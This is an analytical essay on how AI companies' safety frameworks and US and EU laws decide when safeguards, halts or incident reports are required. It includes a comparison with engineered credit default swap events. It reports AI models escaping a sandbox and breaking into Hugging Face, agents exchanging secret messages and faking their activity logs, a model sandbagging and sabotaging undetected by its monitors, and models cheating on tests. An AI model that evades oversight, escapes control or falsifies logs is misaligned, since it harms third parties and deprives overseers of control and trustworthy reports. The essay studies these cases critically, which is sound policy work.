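Anthropic's framework required a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons of mass destruction. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule the ability out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic ruled out that the model needed the next level, ASL-4.

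Requiring a company to act whenever it cannot rule out danger shifts the burden of proof. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 35% chance of being dangerous (95 out of 275). A company that acts only when danger is more likely than not would leave all 275 without safeguards. If it had to act whenever it could not rule out danger, it would apply safeguards to all 275, including the 180 harmless ones, and miss only the five dangerous models that the test did not flag.

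A company can more easily accept those false triggers if the safeguards are cheap and still let it sell the model. The standard also works only if the company tests the model thoroughly.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI applied the same standard on 5 February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and, for the first time, treated one of its models as High for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safeguards, that strong results on all three of its cyber tests were necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule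 out that rating.

The company chooses what counts as a pass. In one of the three tests, the model attacks simulated computer networks and passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). OpenAI's choice was cautious, and a company that averaged the attempts would have reported much lower scores. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its own benchmark of multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges.

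The dispute that followed was about what the High rating required. OpenAI's framework has a table that lists each dangerous ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for in separate columns. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging their research. OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for the report its framework requires on such safeguards.

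The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. On its reading, a High rating requires every safeguard in the table's safeguards column, which makes no exception for models with little autonomy. OpenAI replied that the safeguards against misalignment apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. That phrase appears in the column that describes the risk, not the one that lists the safeguards. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

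A sensible argument supports OpenAI's reading. The only risk the table describes from a model acting on its own is that it could get around OpenAI's controls, and the table links that risk to long-range autonomy. If each safeguard exists to address a listed risk, a model that cannot act on its own for long doesn't need this one.

The Midas Project's reading fits the rest of OpenAI's framework better. An appendix lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. So low autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. In February OpenAI could not do so with much confidence, because it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on the judgement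 of its own experts.

OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each ability. It rated the model High in cyber because it could not rule that ability out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to autonomy too, the safeguards might well have been required even on its own reading.

The accusation had legal weight because SB 53 had come into force a month earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led tests of autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find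 them ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Treating a safety framework the same way would favour the Midas Project, but it is uncertain whether a court would do so.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI that November over the later break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

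### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical threshold should leave less room for this kind of argument. On 20 August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a framework that made "system deployment" conditional on a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers also ask the same question without the role-play. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no to the neutral question, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

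Within about a week, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The limit makes no exception for coding models. In the model card, xAI made a weaker argument and did not mention the limit. It wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". But it also acknowledged that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as its reason for running most of its usual safety tests.

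xAI could have argued that the result was a false trigger. It suggested that the score came partly from the model's safety training, which teaches it to answer any request that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained in this way might also go along with a harmless request to pretend. The LessWrong post doubted that MASK had much to do with the danger xAI wanted to prevent, which was losing control of an AI system. A model with secret goals of its own could behave honestly in tests so that people would trust it.

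But if that criticism is right, a score on either side of 50% is weak grounds for reassurance or alarm, and xAI kept using the test. Gallagher also argued that loss of control may be a greater risk with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because the agent can take actions.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
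| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) shows that this model also exceeded the limit when run without step-by-step reasoning, though it met the limit with reasoning turned on. xAI's rule does not specify whether the two modes count as one system. If they do, their average is 55%, and if they count separately, the mode without reasoning fails.

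xAI also found that an added instruction to be truthful reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. Its framework had described such instructions as one of its safeguards, but the company left this one out of the version it deployed and advised developers to add it themselves.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes testing in line with the framework. The scores for this model and for Grok 4 appear in The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Gallagher called the 49% result an "honesty rate", but it is the rate of dishonesty, so the model passed. It did so by a very small margin. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 49% is about three percentage points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

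The remaining 51% of answers were not necessarily honest, since MASK does not count evasions and refusals as lies. A company could therefore meet the limit by teaching a model to dodge questions. According to the LessWrong post, the older Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

By April 2026 xAI had changed the test too. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) measures honesty with "a modified version" of MASK. The changes may have improved the test, but a score on the modified version does not show whether a model meets a limit set on the original.

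### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike xAI, OpenAI sets no single number for its Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

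OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models had escaped from a locked-down test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. The models used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR later concluded that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

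In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he saw room for dispute over the words "of all severity levels", since OpenAI could argue that the models had not exploited the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

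That objection applies only to the definition based on zero-days, because the definition based on new attacks does not mention severity. Under the second definition, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not novel or that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI later confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it said a different model, Astra, was the first it had rated Critical. It had therefore not given that rating to the unreleased model involved in the break-in, and its posts about Astra do not explain why.

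Even if both models had only High cyber ability, the break-in undermined the argument OpenAI had made about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly acted independently for days, so that ability now seemed to occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

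### Astra and the promise to halt development

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must "halt further development" when a model is Critical in cybersecurity. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI first had to apply this clause to Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in.

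| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical; pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold, while smaller-scale training continues |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical, and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
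| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. The new requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

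OpenAI gave a fuller account eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work to decide whether that work was safe to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some training of Astra.

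By 18 August, some work on Astra met the new requirements, but OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of other tasks. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and said the changes had caused costly research delays.

OpenAI announced its final assessment in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. This is close to the deep access that Johnston thought the Critical level might require. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the time of the announcement.

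Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI did not mention the clause about halting development in any of its four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September, so it is unclear how the company interpreted the clause.

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not honour the clause. In February it had applied the safeguards for High models because it could not rule out that rating. By the same standard, the response to a Critical model was due from 7 August. The clause makes no exception for small training runs or for work that meets new security controls, and OpenAI continued some of both. It also had no written standard for Critical models that would let it end the halt. Its framework contains detailed requirements only for High models. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model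 became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning that update.

On a loose reading, OpenAI did more than it had promised. The clause requires the company to specify standards, but not to publish them, add them to the framework or have anyone approve them. The controls OpenAI listed on 7 August could count as the specification. In that case, the halt ended on the day it began, and the later pauses were voluntary. Alternatively, the clause did not apply until 1 September, when OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding. By then it considered its safeguards adequate, so it did not need to halt.

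The strict reading fits the words better, since a company that continues with part of its development has not halted it. But a complete halt could have delayed safety work. OpenAI said it was using the smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, and that it moved safety research to the secure environments first. Under the loose reading, however, OpenAI could satisfy the clause simply by writing a list of controls and judging them sufficient.

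OpenAI published some evidence that the safeguards worked. In a test of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the test behind the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

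The results on monitoring were less reassuring. Monitoring was one of OpenAI's three main safeguards, along with alignment and security, and it relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

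OpenAI has not said precisely how good this evidence must be. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post on the 2025 version, criticized the framework as very unclear about what level of assurance would suffice, even for High models.

### The pressure not to find a danger

A company has more reason to deny that a model is dangerous when the required response is expensive. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, described this problem when he explained why the company had dropped its commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. He had a reason to emphasise the pressure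 because he was defending the decision to loosen the rules, but his remark also casts doubt on findings his own company had made.

Companies have sometimes acted because they could not rule a danger out, but those cases are a weak test of this pressure. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.3-Codex as a High model. Even the Critical finding on Astra delayed the release by only a few weeks. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have made that finding if it had expected to stop work for a year.

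Whoever decides whether a condition has been met can also avoid an unwanted response by declining to make a finding. In July 2013, after the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's elected president, the United States declined to determine whether this was a coup. American law prohibited most aid to the government of any country whose military had deposed its "duly elected head of government" in a coup, and it did not let the president waive the prohibition. Egypt received about $1.5 billion a year in American aid, including $1.3 billion in military aid.

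Later that month the Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place. State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki said it was not in the national interest to determine this. Because the administration never found that there had been a coup, it did not apply the prohibition, although hardly anyone disputed what the army had done.

That October the administration voluntarily withheld some tanks, aircraft, missiles and cash, and it released the equipment in 2015. Like OpenAI in its partial pauses, the administration chose what to stop and when to resume. In January 2014 Congress passed a spending law that allowed aid to Egypt despite the coup clause, subject to conditions.

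OpenAI's silence about the unreleased model at Hugging Face had a similar effect. Its framework sets no deadline for rating a model after an incident, and no Critical response is due until OpenAI makes a finding. That August, OpenAI wrote a stricter rule for its own staff. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

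## Reporting duties: which model, which event, by when

OpenAI's framework set no deadline for rating the models that broke into Hugging Face. Laws on frontier AI do set deadlines for giving information, though not for halting work. A developer must publish a safety report when it releases a model and notify officials of serious incidents. Companies can still dispute whether a release involves a new model, whether an event was an incident, and when they found out about it.

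### Which releases need a safety report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. In both states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

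The EU AI Act's duties are tied mainly to placing a model on the market. The voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out one way to meet them.

| | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Making the model available to a third party | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Who gets the report | The public | The AI Office |
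| Later changes | New report for a "substantially modified" version | Updated report if changes materially undermine the case that the risks are acceptable |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the act's preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always have duties |

Neither state defines "substantially modified". A large developer must instead explain in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

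Three releases show how much depends on these words. The first two took place in spring 2025, when neither state law was in force, but Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to anyone with a free account within days. It published its first safety report on the model about three weeks after the release. A Google product director told TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch, when Google would publish a report, and that the company had already tested the model's safety.

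Under SB 53, Google could argue that the release was not a deployment because collecting feedback is a form of evaluation. The exception for evaluation makes sense for a few dozen outside testers. If it also covered a model that anyone could use for ordinary work, any company could postpone its report by calling a release experimental.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that it did not surpass the company's o3 model or introduce new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI also published some safety test results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

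That explanation would not work under SB 53, because the law's test is training compute, not how the model compares with the company's best. The developer owes a report on any model over the compute threshold, even if it sells a better one, but not on a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

SB 53 was in force by the third release. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson replied to the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further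 safety evaluations and that these supported the release.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The test scores alone cannot prove that, since a model can score much higher when it uses more computation on each answer. But Google's first explanation would be weak even if it was accurate, because the condition in its framework is a material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new, and the score had more than doubled. Its second explanation is better on safety but does not supply the public report that SB 53 would require if the update was a substantial modification of a frontier model.

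A report can also be published on time but lack required content. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations.

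OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework, under which it published assessments, the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That defence works only if the older assessments cover the same risks, and the Midas Project pointed out that they have no category for loss of control. OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 requires summaries only of assessments it has conducted, but skipping an assessment that its framework promises would break the separate duty to follow the framework.

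The rule on internal use has a similar weakness. A large developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, so a company with no assessment has no summary to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments, or doing them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it assesses these risks, but the company writes that description. The company can also replace the three-month schedule for sending summaries with another "reasonable" one, though in New York the state must agree to the change.

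### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. A developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
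- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In New York, a fall in share value does not count as damage, so if an AI cyberattack cost a listed company $200 million in repairs and $5 billion in market value, only the $200 million would count towards the threshold.

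These definitions exclude most near misses. If a thief copies a model's weights and police recover the drive before anyone has used it, the developer has no duty to report the theft, because nobody was hurt. The developer also would not have to report a model that escaped and took over the controls of a water plant, if engineers shut the model out before anyone was hurt and it had not deceived its developer.

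This also weakens the duty to warn an authority of an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" within 24 hours. The duty applies only if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and three of the four categories require harm to have occurred. If the escaped model was about to poison the water but had not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 might not require a warning.

Harm during testing can be reportable, because the exception for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. If an agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died as a result, the developer would have to report a loss of control. If the same agent caused $40 million of damage but no injuries, the event would fall outside the first three categories.

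The law can require a report before anyone is harmed only when a model misleads its developer. Arnold and Llerena considered whether the July attack on Hugging Face fit this category, before much was known about the attack. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to complete the task. They thought the attack arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The hardest condition to satisfy was the increase in catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for catastrophe to some extent.

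The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

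Later that month, after Snow spoke, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is hard to describe as anything but deception aimed at monitoring, so the first condition now looks much easier to meet. The condition on catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, but an autonomous cyberattack by a model outside its developer's control is the kind of event SB 53 describes as a potential catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face differed from that mainly in scale.

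The narrow definition was a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Some limit is defensible, because METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm officials with reports of little value. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

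However, a developer has to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena objected that officials need reports to find out whether an event involved deception or greater risk, yet the law requires a report only once those facts are established. OpenAI, which had opposed the broader SB 1047, now wants a stronger law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

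### When the clock starts

The period for reporting an AI incident starts when the developer learns of it, and most evidence of when that happened is inside the company. By contrast, the ten-day window for reporting a large shareholding opened on a date that trading records can establish.

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York will give them 72 hours after they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must file an initial report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company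 must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than anything in SB 53, and the category does not depend on whether the model deceived anyone.

Suppose a monitoring system alerts staff on 1 March that an AI agent has disabled its own monitoring and entered another company's network. They are busy with a product launch and do not investigate until April. On 10 April they conclude that a reportable incident took place.

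| Rule | Deadline if the warning starts the clock | Deadline if the conclusion starts it |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 16 March | 25 April |
| New York, 72 hours | 4 March | 13 April |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 6 March | 15 April |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when it has confirmed every part of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk. On that reading, the deadline does not start to run until the developer has finished investigating, so a slow investigation can affect when the report is due far more than the number of days in the law.

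New York's second starting point is meant to prevent this. Once staff have read a warning that makes an incident reasonably likely, the company gains no time by declining to reach a conclusion. The text published by the New York State Senate joins the two starting points with "or" and does not add "whichever comes first", so a developer might claim that it can choose between them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the second starting point useless. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new state office administering the act can make rules, so it could also settle the point.

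Even New York's wording does little about a company that avoids learning the facts. A company that doesn't read its logs can postpone its reporting deadline, perhaps indefinitely, while one that monitors well has to report sooner. To prevent this, the law would need a separate duty to monitor, or a deadline that runs from when the company should have known.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish when a company discovered a problem. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. It allowed investigators from METR and Redwood Research to examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

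Companies do have some reason to report early, because both states let a developer amend its report as it learns more and keep incident reports out of public records. But that confidentiality also means outsiders cannot check whether companies are filing reports at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

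### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. These broader laws let Bonta challenge OpenAI's conduct without first proving that the attack was a critical safety incident.

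Bonta alleges in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed safeguards it used in public products, and misled people about how closely it supervised the work. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days afterward. The two accounts imply different discovery dates, and the discovery date would have set OpenAI's reporting deadline if SB 53 had covered the event.

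OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported as such only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI could have had 80 of them without having to report any to the state in that category. The attorney general obtained the figure through an investigation and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

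OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Those reports are more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required, though OpenAI controlled how much the outside investigators could examine.

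Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each person OpenAI had misled, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

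## Triggers set off by a technicality

If the required response is only a report, a false trigger mostly wastes officials' time. False triggers do more damage when the response is expensive, and they are more likely when someone can profit from them. The clearest examples come from the swaps market.

### Hovnanian's deliberate default

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt, except that the buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the company has a "credit event", such as failing to pay at least $1 million when it is due. The payout depends on the price of the company's cheapest bond, so if that bond trades at 60 cents on the dollar, $100 of protection pays $40. A committee of ten dealers and five investment firms decides whether a credit event has happened.

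In 2017 Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, needed to refinance bonds that would soon fall due. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the unusual condition on which GSO, the credit arm of the investment company Blackstone, offered cheap financing. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8% bonds, and Hovnanian would then refuse to pay that subsidiary its interest on 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest was $1.04 million, just over the $1 million threshold but far too little to let Hovnanian's other lenders demand their money back. Hovnanian had enough cash to pay, and it would still pay everyone else who held the same bonds.

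GSO had bought protection on $333 million of Hovnanian's debt, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018). The deal also created bonds that paid only 5% and ran until 2040, so that they would trade well below face value and increase the payout on GSO's swaps. If the bonds traded at 60 cents on the dollar, the swaps would pay about $133 million. GSO passed some of its expected profit to Hovnanian through the cheap financing. The payout would come from companies that had sold the swaps, such as the hedge fund Solus, which had sold $260.5 million of protection because it thought Hovnanian was less likely to default than market prices implied.

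Solus sued, but in January 2018 the court refused to block the deal because Solus had not shown that it would suffer harm that money could not repair later. In April, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American swaps, warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such deals might be market manipulation. Hovnanian Enterprises skipped the payment anyway, and explained in a filing that the terms of its new bonds prohibited it from paying the subsidiary.

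The swaps would pay out only if the interest was still unpaid when a grace period ended. GSO and Solus settled on 30 May, before the grace period ended. After its promise not to pay was waived, Hovnanian paid the missing interest, so no credit event occurred, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020). Solus dropped its lawsuit. Hovnanian made no settlement payment and kept the cheap financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018).

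### The new definition of a missed payment

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the standard contracts, changed the definition in July 2019. Its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019) excludes a missed payment unless it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. This requirement applies only if the parties to a swap choose it.

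ISDA also listed signs of an arranged default, including a deal made mainly to benefit someone who holds swaps, a company with enough cash to pay, and missed payments only on debt that its own affiliates hold. Hovnanian's default would have shown all of these. Another optional term reduces the payout on some bonds issued for less than 95% of their face value, which makes it less profitable to create a cheap bond to raise the payout.

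Solus's expert witness, a former chief executive of ISDA, had told the court that the market needed a bright-line rule and that banning engineered defaults would require inquiring into the company's intentions. ISDA's new rule gives up some certainty, because the committee must now weigh signs that may conflict. ISDA also accepted that the rule could exclude some missed payments that nobody had arranged. The committee has no duty to investigate, and it may presume that a missed payment reflects financial trouble unless someone gives it evidence to the contrary, so a secret deal could still work.

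Hovnanian was not the only case. The American regulator counted 14 opportunistic strategies in the swaps market over two and a half years, according to vLex's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events*. Some deals instead favored traders who had bet that a company would not default. Bloomberg reported that market participants thought a hedge fund had designed its loan to the newspaper chain McClatchy to reward such traders.

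### Windstream's lease

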